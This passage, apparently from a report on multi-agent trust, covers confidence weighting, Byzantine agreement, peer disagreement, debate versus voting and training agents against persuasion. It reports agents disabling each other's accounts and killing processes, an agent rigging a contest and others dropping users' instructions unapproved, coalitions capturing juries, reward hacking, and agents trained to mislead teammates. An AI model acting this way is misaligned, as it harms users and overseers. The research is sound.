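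Weighting claims by the agents' stated confidence makes sense if the agents are calibrated, meaning they are right 80 percent of the time when they state 0.80 confidence. Starting from even odds, a calibrated 0.80 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 4, and 0.99 to a ratio of 99.

One overconfident sender can reverse the result. Suppose the receiver starts with odds of 3 to 1 that the patch works. Two calibrated reviewers say with 0.80 confidence that it fails. A third says with 0.99 confidence that it works, but is right only 80 percent of the time. If the receiver takes every figure at face value, it gets odds of 3 × 99 / (4 × 4), or 18.6 to 1, and merges the patch. If it replaces the 99 with 4, to match the third reviewer's actual accuracy, the odds fall to 0.75 to 1, so the patch probably does not work.

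*CortexDebate* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) treats any confidence above 0.8 as 0.8. This would fix the example, but it would also discount a reviewer that was certain because it had watched an attack succeed. The paper also compared ways of deciding which agents should listen to which, using five small models. The average score across eight sets of questions was 62.7 percent without weighting, 62.1 percent with self-rated confidence, and 66.7 percent with ratings by other agents. A fuller formula, which also favoured agents that held different views and took an active part, reached 69.4 percent.

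After a discussion, an agent may be confident only because the others agree with it. In the debates that Bertalanič and Fortuna ran, agents adopted the most common answer among their peers up to 85.5 percent of the time. A receiver that uses the agents' confidence should therefore ask for it before they talk to each other.

The receiving agent could also ignore what other agents say about themselves and look at how accurate they have been. The method in *Remember and Reweight* (2026) finds earlier debates that resemble the current one and marks a peer's answer as reliable only if that peer was usually right in them. This resembles the Beta reputation method, but with a separate record for each kind of situation. Neither method makes the peers' errors independent, so several agents with excellent records can still make the same mistake.

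### Reaching agreement when some members are faulty

Sometimes a group needs all its honest members to make the same decision, for example so that they all run the same version of a program. Computer scientists call the ability to do this despite dishonest members Byzantine fault tolerance, after *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease. In the problem, a commander sends an order to his lieutenants, and some of the group, possibly including the commander, are traitors. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent.

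Loyal generals exchanging ordinary messages can be sure of agreeing on a plan only if fewer than one third of all the generals are traitors. Suppose there is one traitor among a commander and two lieutenants. The first lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, but the second reports that the commander told him "retreat". The first lieutenant cannot tell which of them is the traitor, so he has to attack in case the commander is loyal. By the same reasoning, a second lieutenant who did hear "retreat" has to retreat. A treacherous commander can therefore split them by sending each a different order. With a fourth general and still only one traitor, the loyal lieutenants can compare what they heard and follow the majority.

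The limit assumes that the method must work whatever a traitor does, including telling different generals different things. It also assumes that loyal generals follow the procedure exactly, that every message arrives unaltered, and that receivers know who sent each message and notice if one is missing. If the generals can sign their orders in a way nobody can forge, the limit disappears, because a lieutenant can no longer lie about what the commander wrote.

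The guarantee's main limit is that it covers agreement, not truth. A group of four agents, one of them faulty, can follow the procedure correctly and still merge a bad patch because an honest commander was mistaken about it.

Language-model agents do not reliably reach even this kind of agreement. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of agents to settle on a number when no agent had a preferred one. The groups often failed even without a faulty member, mostly because they ran out of time or stalled, and larger groups failed more often. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) reports that groups failed even when fewer than one third of their members were faulty, a level at which a suitable procedure would have succeeded. Adding classical filters, which discard extreme values before an agent updates its own value, restored agreement when all the agents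 could talk to each other.

Surprisingly, *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent Systems* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that its method, CP-WBFT, succeeded with six faulty agents out of seven, or 85.7 percent. Each agent adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident. The group then chooses the answer with the highest average confidence and counts supporters only to break a tie. In one example, six agents answered 18 with a confidence of 0.005 and one answered 6 with a confidence of 0.656, so the group chose 6.

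This does not contradict the classical limit, which rules out only methods that work against every possible behaviour of the traitors. A method could still work against honest mistakes when something else reveals who is right. The six "faulty" agents were weaker models that answered as well as they could, and none of them coordinated lies or told its neighbours different things. Zheng and colleagues also used only ten questions per task, chosen so that the stronger model did well and the weaker one badly.

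The most successful version used a classifier that estimated an agent's confidence from its internal activity, after training on answers already marked right or wrong. With every agent connected to every other, the group got all ten questions right. When the agents stated their own confidence instead, the group got nine of ten mathematics questions right, but at least 65 percent of the "faulty" agents' initial answers had also been right. Also using stated confidence, the group got three of ten right on questions about which requests are safe to answer.

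A receiver usually cannot inspect the internal activity of unfamiliar agents, so it has to rely on the confidence they state. Because CP-WBFT averages the confidence behind each answer and ignores how many agents gave it, a single lying agent that always claimed 1.0 could outvote six honest agents that stated even slightly lower confidence.

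## Settling disagreements between agents

When one reviewer approves the patch and an equally reliable one rejects it, their reports cancel out and leave the odds at 3 to 1. But this calculation leaves out why the reviewers disagree, which may show that one report is irrelevant or that both are true.

### What the disagreement is about

The reviewers may have different evidence. If the second reviewer tested an old version of the patch, its rejection isn't evidence about the new one, and the odds rise to 12 to 1. The reviewers can resolve this by sharing what they observed, such as their logs, as well as their verdicts.

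Agents may also disagree because they reason differently from the same evidence. If both read the same log and only one noticed an error message near the end, exchanging logs won't help. They need to find the first step where their reasoning differs, so the receiver can check that step.

Agents sometimes appear to disagree only because they use a word differently. One reviewer may call a security flaw closed when the published attack fails, and another only when every variation fails too. In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers suggests banning the disputed phrase and seeing whether any disagreement is left. Without the word "closed", these reviewers may agree that the published attack fails and that one variation still succeeds. This test takes one question, so it is worth trying first.

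Evidence can't settle a disagreement between agents that want different things. Anthropic told three copies of a model to translate the same program into a new programming language, but assigned each copy a different language and did not mention the others. The agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that kept killing each other's programs. With Claude Mythos 5, 98 percent of the 120 runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked the others out. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never ended. When agents made peace, they had often realised that their instructions conflicted, and they asked for a human to decide.

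A conflict of goals can also look like a dispute about evidence. In several of the Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to hold a performance contest between the languages. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that seemed neutral but would probably favour Rust. The losing agents then accepted the result and dropped their own users' instructions, although no user had approved the deal.

### Why ideal reasoners would end up agreeing

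In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), Robert Aumann considered two agents who start with the same probabilities and revise them by Bayes' rule as they learn different things. He proved that if their current probabilities for a claim are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that each agent knows the other's probability, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

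For example, suppose both reviewers start at 3 to 1. The first runs a test that favours the patch by 4 to 1 and reaches 12 to 1, or 0.92. The second runs a separate test that counts against the patch by 4 to 1 and reaches 0.75 to 1, or 0.43. Each then tells the other only its probability. Because the first knows where the second started, it can work out the strength of the second's evidence and divide its own odds by 4. The second likewise multiplies its odds by 4. Both are now at 3 to 1, although neither has described its test. In more complicated cases the agents may have to exchange figures several times, but John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that they still reach agreement if the number of possible observations is finite.

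Real agents rarely meet these conditions. Two models from different companies have no reason to start with the same probabilities. Suppose the second reviewer gives the sender's claim no weight, so it starts at odds of 1 to 1. Its test lowers those odds to 1 to 4, a probability of 0.20. The first reviewer, still assuming that both started at 3 to 1, concludes that the second has seen evidence worth 12 to 1 against the patch. Its own odds were 12 to 1 in favor, so it lowers them to even, when the correct figure is 3 to 1. The reviewers can avoid this mistake by reporting how much their tests changed their odds instead of reporting their final odds.

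Language models also don't reliably follow Bayes' rule, as the very different effects of similar messages on Qwen and Gemma showed. Messages can get lost, which prevents common knowledge, and a sender can lie about its probability. The theorem is still useful because if two agents have exchanged probabilities and continue to disagree, at least one of its conditions must have failed, and the receiver can try to find out which.

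Agents can agree without having used all their evidence. Suppose the patch works only if two servers have the same setting, and each reviewer knows the setting of one server. Without knowing the other setting, each gives the patch a probability of 0.50. They agree, yet they could settle the question by telling each other the setting they know. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) gives a similar example with three coin tosses, where the question is whether the number of heads is odd. Knowing two of the tosses doesn't help, because the answer depends on all three.

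### When two equally good judges disagree

If reviewers still disagree after sharing all their evidence, one of them has probably reasoned badly. Philosophers have argued about what you should do when you disagree with a peer, meaning someone as well informed and competent as you are.

In *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), David Christensen imagines that you and a friend each work out in your heads how to split a restaurant bill. You get $43 each, and your friend, who is right as often as you are, gets $45. Christensen thinks you should now be about equally confident in the two answers. Adam Elga defends a general version of this view in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007). He argues that before doing the sum, you would have said that if the two of you disagreed, each was equally likely to be right, and finding out that you do disagree gives you no reason to change that judgment.

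Elga's best argument is that favouring your own answer in every disagreement would lead to an absurd result. After a hundred disagreements, you could conclude that you had probably been right in most of them and were therefore the better judge, even though no one had checked a single answer.

Thomas Kelly's best argument against giving peers equal weight concerns the original evidence. Suppose two reviewers read the same log, which supports a probability of 0.20 that a patch works. One reads it correctly and says 0.20, while the other misreads it and says 0.80. If they give each other equal weight, both move to 0.50. The reviewer who was right gives up a correct answer, and the log affects the result only through the two reviewers' readings of it. If both had misread the log, at 0.70 and 0.90, they would meet at 0.80 and be no closer on average to 0.20. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order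 Evidence* (2010), Kelly therefore argues that you should count both the original evidence and the fact that a peer disagrees, and that how far you should move depends on how well you reasoned from that evidence.

The trouble with Kelly's advice is that the reviewer who misread the log will also think its reasoning was good. Christensen's answer is to assess the other person without relying on the reasoning in dispute, and an ordinary program can do this by looking only at past records. Suppose the reviewer who approves the patch is right 90 percent of the time on good and bad patches alike, and the one who rejects it is right 80 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the likelihood ratio for this pair of verdicts is

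(0.90 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.80) = 0.18 / 0.08 = 2.25.

This raises the receiver's odds from 3:1 to 6.75:1, a probability of about 0.87, so it should merge. If the records had been equal, the probability would have stayed at 0.75.

The receiver can also reread the log, just as the diners can use a calculator, though philosophers usually rule out this kind of rechecking. Until the receiver has reread the log, equal weight is the better guide to what it should believe. On Kelly's argument, rereading is worthwhile because the log supports one answer regardless of how the reviewers split.

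The philosophers' advice to split the difference applies to peers who have the same evidence. If two reviewers each start with 0.75 confidence in a claim and reach 0.92 after running separate tests, averaging their answers gives the receiver 0.92, but the combined evidence justifies 0.98.

### Working out which claims stand

Agents in a dispute give reasons, then reasons against those reasons, and it can be hard to keep track of what is left. In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published a method for this. An argumentation framework is a list of arguments together with a record of which ones attack which. Take three arguments about the patch:

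- A: The patch is safe.
- B: A test failed.
- C: That test ran on the old version.

C attacks B, and B attacks A. The receiver first accepts every argument that nothing attacks, then rejects every argument that an accepted one attacks. It repeats both steps, ignoring the rejected arguments, until nothing changes. Here it accepts C, rejects B and then accepts A. Dung calls the accepted arguments, A and C, the grounded extension.

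C only makes the test failure irrelevant to the new version, so B is still true as a record of what happened. The result can change when new arguments arrive. If somebody shows that the log has the wrong version number, that attacks C, and the receiver then has to reject C, accept B and reject A.

Now suppose there are only two arguments. One reviewer says the patch closes the flaw because the attack failed in its run, and the other says the patch leaves the flaw open because the attack succeeded in its run. Each argument attacks the other, so there is no unattacked argument to start from. The grounded extension is therefore empty, and the disagreement stays unresolved.

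Dung also defined preferred extensions, which are the largest sets of arguments that don't attack each other and that attack every argument that attacks them. Each reviewer's argument is one such set by itself. A credulous receiver accepts any argument in at least one preferred extension, so it could accept either. A sceptical receiver accepts only arguments in all of them, so here it accepts neither. The receiver should be sceptical because it has 10 to lose and 2 to gain.

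A sceptical receiver can sometimes still reach a decision when agents disagree. Suppose one reviewer says that a patch never touches the faulty code, and another says that it rewrites that code and breaks the login page. These claims contradict each other, and each attacks "the patch is ready to merge", which in turn attacks "keep the old version for now". There are two preferred extensions, one for each reviewer's account, and both contain "keep the old version for now". The receiver can therefore hold off on the merge without finding out which reviewer is right. The grounded extension doesn't support this conclusion because it is empty.

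The method doesn't check whether an argument is true. A dishonest sender could write "that test ran on the old version" with no basis, and if nobody objected, C would stand and the patch would pass. So the receiver has to check each argument like any other claim. Dung's basic framework also treats all attacks as equally strong, so a vague doubt defeats an argument as completely as a demonstrated failure does.

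### Debate or a vote

When checking a claim is impractical, a group of agents can debate it or vote. In 2023 debate looked better, because it had clearly beaten a majority vote in the arithmetic test by Du and colleagues. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the effects of voting and debate in *Debate or Vote*. They had five copies of a small model answer questions from seven question sets, took a vote on the first answers, and then let the agents debate for two, three or five rounds. The table gives average accuracy, using the best of the nine debate set-ups for each model.

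| Model | One agent | Best debate | Vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

Most of debate's apparent gain over a single agent therefore comes from having several answers to count. Part of voting's lead over debate comes from arithmetic questions, on which Qwen scored 99 percent with voting and 76 percent with debate. Without those questions, Qwen scores about 73 percent with either method, but Llama still scores over two points higher with voting.

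Choi and colleagues explain the result with a model in which each agent keeps a count for every possible answer and adds one whenever a peer gives that answer. This is much like drawing a ball from an urn with three red balls and two blue ones, then putting it back with another of the same colour. The share of red balls rises from 0.60 to 0.67 if you draw red and falls to 0.50 if you draw blue. Because red is more likely, the average share is still 0.60. Repeated draws can make the urn very one-sided, but the average share of red stays the same. In the same way, debate makes agents more certain without bringing them closer to the truth on average.

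The main question is whether agents only count how many others gave each answer. An agent that can recognise a sound proof gives it more weight than a bad one, which breaks the symmetry that the result depends on. Choi and colleagues showed how much this could matter by locking in every correct answer as soon as an agent gave it, which is only possible if the answers are already known. Qwen's accuracy after five rounds rose from 70.8 to 82.9 percent, well above the vote. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts their theory with one by Hu and colleagues, who proved that debate can beat a majority vote under certain conditions. The two results rest on different assumptions and don't contradict each other.

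Another possible objection is that debate and voting use different amounts of computing. In a debate, each agent reads what the others wrote, so the cost grows quickly. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates how many independent answers the same number of tokens would buy:

*KT* + (*T* − 1) *K* (*K* − 1) *r*

*K* is the number of agents, *T* is the number of rounds, and *r* is the share of one call's tokens used for the answer rather than the question. With five agents, two rounds and *r* = 0.5, the total is 10 + 10 = 20, so that debate is fairly compared with a vote among 20 answers rather than five.

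Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also reviewed nine published studies. In 123 comparisons, a group of communicating agents beat a single answer, but in 53 of these the lead disappeared when the opponent could take several samples. Against sampled or budget-matched opponents, the groups scored 4.2 points lower on average. Newer experiments show the same pattern. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), three small models debating for three rounds beat one model by 3 to 7 points where there was room to improve, but had no advantage over a vote among nine independent answers. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) tested much stronger models and found that a vote scored 94.4 percent on general knowledge and five rounds of debate scored 93.8, a difference that chance could easily explain.

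### When discussion does help

A simple model by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi suggests when debate should help. Suppose that in each round, 30 percent of the agents with wrong answers switch to the right one, and 10 percent of those with right answers switch to a wrong one. If 60 percent are right at the start, 12 percent of the group improves and 6 percent gets worse, so accuracy rises to 66 percent. If 90 percent are right at the start, only 3 percent improves while 9 percent gets worse, and accuracy falls to 84. The break-even point is

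0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75,

and accuracy moves towards it from either side. Debate should therefore help agents on questions they find hard and harm them on questions they find easy. The model assumes that these rates stay the same however many peers are right, which is unlikely in practice.

How well agents settle disagreements depends on which agents are involved. In legal reasoning, *L-MAD* (2026) found that models with 30 billion or more parameters generally did better by negotiating a consensus, while models with 8 billion did better by voting, because when negotiating they tended to adopt the first or dominant line of reasoning even when it was wrong. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* found that teams of different models overturned 63.7 percent of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9 percent for teams of identical models.

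Some researchers have changed the debate itself. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, collect a larger pool of first answers and start the debate with a selection that contains as many different ones as possible, so that the right answer is more likely to be among them. They also train agents to state their confidence accurately and to use the confidence that other agents state. With these changes, debate beat a majority vote on six sets of questions. Wu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group Perspective Matters*, leave the language models unchanged and train a separate program to choose which peers each agent reads in the next round, so that a minority doesn't simply give in to the majority.

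### When the minority is right

Voting discards whatever information the losing side had. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), three models from different companies discussed 1,754 questions. The models split two to one on 686 of them, and the lone model was right in 25.5 percent of those splits.

If reviewers of patches split in the same way, two approvals and one rejection would give the patch a probability of at most 0.745. At that probability, merging would lose about 1.06 on average, so the majority's approval would not justify it. If the receiver had treated the three reviewers as independent and used the earlier likelihood ratios, it would have calculated odds of 12 to 1, a probability of 0.92, and merged the patch.

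He and colleagues trained a small classifier to detect when a majority was wrong. It used 22 features of each debate, such as whether the lone model held its position throughout, whether it brought in new arguments or found an error, and whether the others had merely endorsed each other. When the classifier's decision to overturn a majority changed whether the answer was right, it corrected a wrong answer 81.2 percent of the time. A language model that judged the same debates accepted more correct minority answers, but it also overturned so many correct majorities that the group would have done better without it.

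The 81.2 percent figure is probably somewhat optimistic. The researchers chose the classifier's threshold separately for each set of questions, using the same predictions they used to measure its success. Eight of the features also came from GPT-4o's assessment of the arguments, so the classifier depended on language models more than the researchers suggest. Still, most of the features are easy for a receiver to look for, and none requires knowing the right answer.

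### When the decisive facts are spread out

In all these experiments, the agents had the same question and the same facts, so discussion could help them reason but could not give them new evidence. Discussion should matter more when each agent knows something that the others don't.

Psychologists study this with hidden profiles, which Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced in 1985. Suppose four agents must choose between two patches, P and Q. All four know the same three points in favour of P, and each also knows one point in favour of Q that the others don't. If all the points are equally important, each agent has more reasons to choose P, but together they have four points for Q and only three for P. If they voted before discussing, all four would choose P, the worse patch, and there would be no dissenter to warn the receiver.

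Anthropic gave problems of this kind to groups of four agents, who discussed two options in matters such as hiring, investment or buying property and then voted. Each model played 400 episodes. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85 percent of the time. Groups of other models did so only 17 to 36 percent of the time, which is worse than chance, because the shared facts favored the worse option. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly 100 percent of the time, so the groups' difficulty was in pooling the facts rather than weighing them.

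Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment with an open-weight model gave a similar result. When the evidence was split, debate did better than a vote that used less computing, but still scored worse than random guessing among the four options.

According to Anthropic, human groups fail at this in two ways. People don't mention what only they know, or they mention it and then drop it once the others seem to agree with one another. More suspicion would make the second problem worse. Suppose the shared facts favour option P over option Q by 4 to 1, and one agent then reports that P fails on the company's own servers. An honest agent would make this report in 80 percent of the cases where Q is better and 10 percent of those where P is better. The report therefore favours Q by 8 to 1, so the group should end up favouring Q by 2 to 1.

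A suspicious listener may think there is an even chance that the speaker would say this whether or not it was true. The two rates then become 90 and 55 percent, and the ratio falls to 1.6. The listener still favors P, at odds of about 2.4 to 1. General suspicion doesn't weaken the shared facts, because the listener already knows them without relying on the speaker. It weakens only the facts that the listener has to learn from others, which are the ones the group most needs to hear.

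A better approach is to ask each agent what it knows that the others may not, and how it knows it, before any discussion. The receiver can then count reasons instead of votes and check the ones that would change the decision. The receiver could also give all the facts to one agent, which was by far the most accurate method in Anthropic's experiment. A lying agent could add false facts under either approach, so the receiver still has to base its trust on each agent's record.

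### Juries of agents

A group that regularly settles disputes may want a procedure that penalizes members for cheating. Google DeepMind tested this in *AI Agents Can Self-Govern*, a paper dated 4 December 2026. According to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries*, 100 agents, most running on Gemini 4 models, worked on 71 mathematical conjectures written in Lean and added their proofs to a shared library. The researchers ran more than 200 simulations under 37 conditions.

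Without governance, 44 to 50 percent of the proofs were fraudulent. When agents could review each other's work and impose penalties through peer juries, they did so without specific instructions to watch each other. They retracted every fraudulent proof, expelled every offender, and punished no honest agents.

The system broke down when about half of the agents formed a dishonest coalition, took over the juries, and used them to remove honest agents. EconoTimes reports that independent juries and juries of agents designated as "police" resisted these takeovers better.

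The coalition's size strongly affects how many juries it controls. Suppose the system draws five jurors at random and decides by majority. If 10 percent of the agents are dishonest, they control about 1 jury in 100. At 30 percent they control 16 in 100, and at 50 percent they control half. Larger juries help while the coalition is a minority. With 15 jurors, a 30 percent coalition controls only 5 juries in 100, but a 50 percent coalition still controls half. Each wrongful expulsion also increases the coalition's share. If 50 dishonest agents expel 10 of the 50 honest ones, they control about 60 percent of the next five-member juries.

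Choosing jurors from outside the group breaks this cycle, although someone then has to vouch for the outsiders. The experiment was also favourable to juries because software can check a Lean proof, which gave honest jurors a reliable way to find out who was right. A jury deciding whether a patch is safe would have to rely much more on its members' opinions.

### Keeping a dissent, waiting or calling a human

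The receiver should keep a minority report in its claim record even after deciding against it, at least until someone has checked its basis. The receiver should delay the decision if the dissenter has evidence that the other agents lack and that would change the outcome if true. The number of agents who disagree with the dissenter matters much less.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) studied how cheating spreads among agents that share a record of their work. An honest agent's warning was effective before the system had accepted a cheat, but largely failed afterwards. A single line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying. Rejection alone gave only partial protection, since many agents that saw a rejected cheat in the record still cheated. A warning about the patch should therefore reach the other agents before the merge. If the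 receiver later reverses the merge, it should announce the reversal in the same place it announced the merge.

Suspending judgment makes sense when the remaining arguments attack only each other and no affordable check would decide between them. The receiver still has to choose what to do in the meantime, and for the patch the safe choice is to leave the main program unchanged. If a check is coming, the receiver should wait only as long as the check is worth more than the work lost to the delay. At a probability of 0.75, the specialist's check is worth 1.0 after the fee. If each day of waiting loses 0.3 in held-up work, the receiver should wait up to three days, and reject the patch if the check would take longer.

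Asking a human also takes up their time, so the receiver shouldn't do it for every dispute. If the human can tell for certain whether the patch works, their answer is worth up to 1.5 when the probability that it works is 0.75, but only about 0.2 after two independent approvals have raised that probability to 0.98. Some disputes need a human whatever the probability. Agents whose users have given them conflicting instructions can't decide between themselves whose instructions should take priority, and a group can't judge a side that may control it. A human is also needed when nobody in the group has the authority to approve an action that the group can't undo.

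The human needs to know exactly which claim is in dispute, what each side observed and what will happen if nobody answers. The receiver should pass on the minority's report in its original words, because a summary written by the majority may leave out the fact that matters.

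## Training agents to accept true claims and reject false ones

Most of the methods so far put rules around a language model, such as a separate call to judge a claim or ordinary code that counts a sender's past successes. A developer can also train the model itself to handle messages better. The result is a learned agent, whose handling of messages comes from training rather than written rules. Training may also be why many models accept each other's claims too easily.

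### Why ordinary training may produce credulous agents

A common explanation for why models accept false claims is that developers reward them for pleasing people, who like agreement, and that training seldom includes senders who lie.

Training on human feedback may make agents too ready to believe each other. *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Sharma and colleagues that links such training to agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs, but applying this finding to other agents' claims is a further inference. Agents may also see too few false messages in training to learn caution. This is mostly conjecture, because developers rarely publish how often their models meet false messages in training, but it is easy to see how it would work. If 98 percent of the messages in training are true, an agent that believes everything is already right 98 percent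 of the time, and only the other 2 percent can teach it to be more careful.

Rewarding agents for accurate verdicts can still favour accepting claims without checking them. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied two agents that work together for ten episodes. In each episode, each agent solves a task and then reviews the other's work. The rule is to accept the work only after reading the other agent's complete log, and otherwise to reject it. The log is too long for the messages the agents may send, so an agent that follows the rule always rejects. But the other agent's work is right about 87 percent of the time, and the agents learn after each review whether their verdicts were correct, so an agent that follows the rule is usually told it was wrong.

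If the work is right with probability *p* and a matching verdict earns 10 points, accepting blindly earns 10*p* on average and rejecting earns 10(1 − *p*), so accepting earns more whenever *p* is above 0.5. An agent trained with this reward would learn to merge the patch when *p* is 0.75, even though merging loses 1 on average.

The developer could add a penalty *h* for accepting bad work. If a right verdict otherwise earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, the threshold becomes

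(2 + *h*) / (4 + *h*).

A penalty of 8 gives 10/12, the threshold for the patch. At Luo and colleagues' 87 percent, the penalty must be above 11 for rejecting to be the better choice, and the required penalty grows without limit as the other agent approaches perfect accuracy.

This is a proof about which behaviour is advantageous, not a training run. But ordinary Qwen3.6-27B agents also learned this behaviour from the feedback in their memory. None accepted work without the log in the first episode, but by the sixth, all had done so at least once. After its rejections, one agent wrote in a note to itself, "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing".

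Zhou and colleagues trained models with a reward for right answers while showing them answers from two peers, one always right and one always wrong. When the researchers then tested the models with two wrong peers, the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B on mathematics problems fell from 73 to 5 percent. The same model scored 65 percent when it trained without peers. The version trained with peers had apparently learned to choose between their answers instead of solving the problem. Judging by the percentages, the test seems to have had only 37 questions. The comparison also covers only trained models, so it doesn't show how much of this conformity came from the training.

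Some apparent credulity is also just ignorance. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) tested 23 open models by telling them that their peers unanimously agreed on a wrong answer. The models gave up 23 percent of their correct answers on a broad knowledge test and 71 percent on a test of factual recall. They yielded much less on subjects they knew well, with a correlation of −0.92 between knowledge and yielding across 57 subjects. Model size made no difference. An agent that defers on subjects it knows little about may be behaving sensibly.

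### How an agent learns to mislead

Before language models, researchers used reinforcement learning to train agents to communicate from scratch. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and learns to repeat the ones that earn a reward. Foerster and colleagues published an early example in 2016. The messages were typically numbers with no fixed meaning, and the agents worked out a code that helped the team. All the agents shared one reward, so none gained by misleading the others.

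*Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Mitchell, Blumenkamp and Prorok, 2020) uses the same kind of task as Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), who gave one agent a goal of its own. Six agents try to visit every free square of a grid as fast as possible. Each sees only part of the grid and sends its neighbours a coded description of what it sees. Once the team has learned to cooperate, the researchers freeze its behaviour and train one agent to cover as much ground as it can by itself. Messages that send the others to the wrong places leave more ground for this agent, so training reinforces them even though nobody tells it to lie.

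The selfish agent covered more than four times as much ground as its average teammate. In the time a perfect team would need to finish, the group covered 45 percent of the free squares, compared with about 71 percent for a fully cooperative team. Agents that wandered at random without communicating also covered 45 percent.

An operator that trains its agent on the number of patches merged creates the same incentive. Even without intending to deceive, the agent can learn with enough practice which reports get a patch merged.

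### Early defences

Mitchell and colleagues looked for messages that were inconsistent with each other. Agents that are close together see overlapping parts of the world, so their honest messages should partly agree. The researchers trained a Gaussian process, a statistical model, to predict how much two agents' messages should have in common, given where the agents are. The receiving agent then compares three explanations of each message: it is true, it describes a realistic scene that isn't there, or it describes something no honest agent would report. From this comparison, it uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the sender is truthful. It multiplies the message by that probability before adding it to the others, so a message with a probability of 0.05 has almost no effect.

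In one test, six agents each saw a small piece of a picture and had to decide whether the picture showed an airplane or a car. They were right 75 percent of the time when all of them were honest. One agent trained to mislead the others reduced accuracy to 50 percent, the same as guessing, and the filter brought it back to 75 percent. When the misleading agent had trained against the filter, accuracy was only 64 percent.

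Accuracy also depended on how many liars the filter allowed for. With two liars among eight agents, accuracy was 75 percent when the filter allowed for up to two and 58 percent when it allowed for at most one. Mitchell and colleagues point out that no filter can catch every liar without also harming honest agents, because a good enough liar can make its messages look just like honest ones.

In *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2022) trained a defence against an attacker that learns. They took over one member of a team and trained it to alter its messages to reduce the team's reward as much as possible, while keeping the messages close to normal. They then trained a filter with two parts. A detector estimates which messages the attacker has altered, and a second program tries to restore the original content so the receiver doesn't lose it.

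The tests were a hunting game, a traffic simulation and battles in the computer game StarCraft II. In the hunting game, the attack lowered the team's score by 33 to 40 percent, and the filter recovered most of the loss. When the researchers froze the filter and let the attacker train again, the score fell by 20 to 30 percent. They therefore trained attackers and filters in turn, each against a mixture of all the earlier opponents, and used a mixture of the resulting filters. The mixture scored better than a single filter in every test, but only by about 2 to 11 percent.

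Both filters examine messages, whereas *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication* (Piazza and Behzadan, 2023) compares what a sender says with what it does. All agents on a team make decisions with the same program, so a receiver can run its own copy on the sender's reported view to see what a teammate in that position would do. If the sender's actual move is nearly as good as the best one, the receiver counts it as consistent with the report and trusts the sender more. Otherwise, it trusts the sender less.

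They tested this on the grid task with three cooperative agents and one selfish one. The action-based method worked about as well as a message filter under ideal conditions. When the cooperative agents retrained to cope with the liar, their messages changed and the filter no longer recognised them, but the action-based method worked as well as before. However, it led receivers to distrust honest agents more often than to trust the liar. It also assumes that the receiver knows how an honest sender would decide, and a liar could defeat it by acting as if its lies were true.

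The same idea applies to the patch. Suppose operators install 90 percent of their good patches on their own machines, but only 45 percent of their bad ones. If the receiver can see that the sender's operator has installed this patch, the odds that it is good double from 3 to 1 to 6 to 1, which is enough to merge it.

Much of this research has since moved to language models, which write messages in ordinary language and can work with agents they have never trained with. A filter for one team's private code is not useful in that setting, but the underlying ideas are still used. For example, the vigilance harness also adjusts its trust in an adviser after each message.

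### Training on good and bad persuasion

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, found that rewarding a credulous language model only for rejecting false claims works poorly. They instead trained models both to reject false claims and to accept true ones.

Two small models discussed trivia questions, and at each turn one of them wrote several alternative replies. A persuading model argued from logic, emotion or its own credibility, and the model it was trying to persuade wrote one reply that gave in and one that resisted. Each reply led to further replies, forming a tree up to four turns deep.

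Each reply scores 1 if its answer is right and 0 otherwise, plus the scores of all the replies that branch from it. A reply that only says "I disagree" scores 0 by itself, but if it leads to two right answers, it scores 2 and ranks above a reply that politely gives in and leads to none. The researchers paired replies to the same message and trained models to prefer the one with the higher score. The better reply resisted the message more often than it accepted it, so they discarded some of the pairs that favored resisting to balance the two.

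The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-70B on new conversations, half of which pushed it away from a right answer and half towards one.

| Training | Kept the right answer | Adopted the right answer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 62% | 58% |
| Accepting only | 42% | 66% | 54% |
| Resisting only | 51% | 14% | 32% |
| Both | 80% | 69% | 75% |

One-sided training fails because the model never has to judge whether a claim is true. If the other speaker is wrong in every example, the model can get a perfect score by never changing its answer, which is much easier to learn than checking the claim. Training this model only to resist didn't even make it better at keeping right answers, partly because some of the trained versions began refusing to answer.

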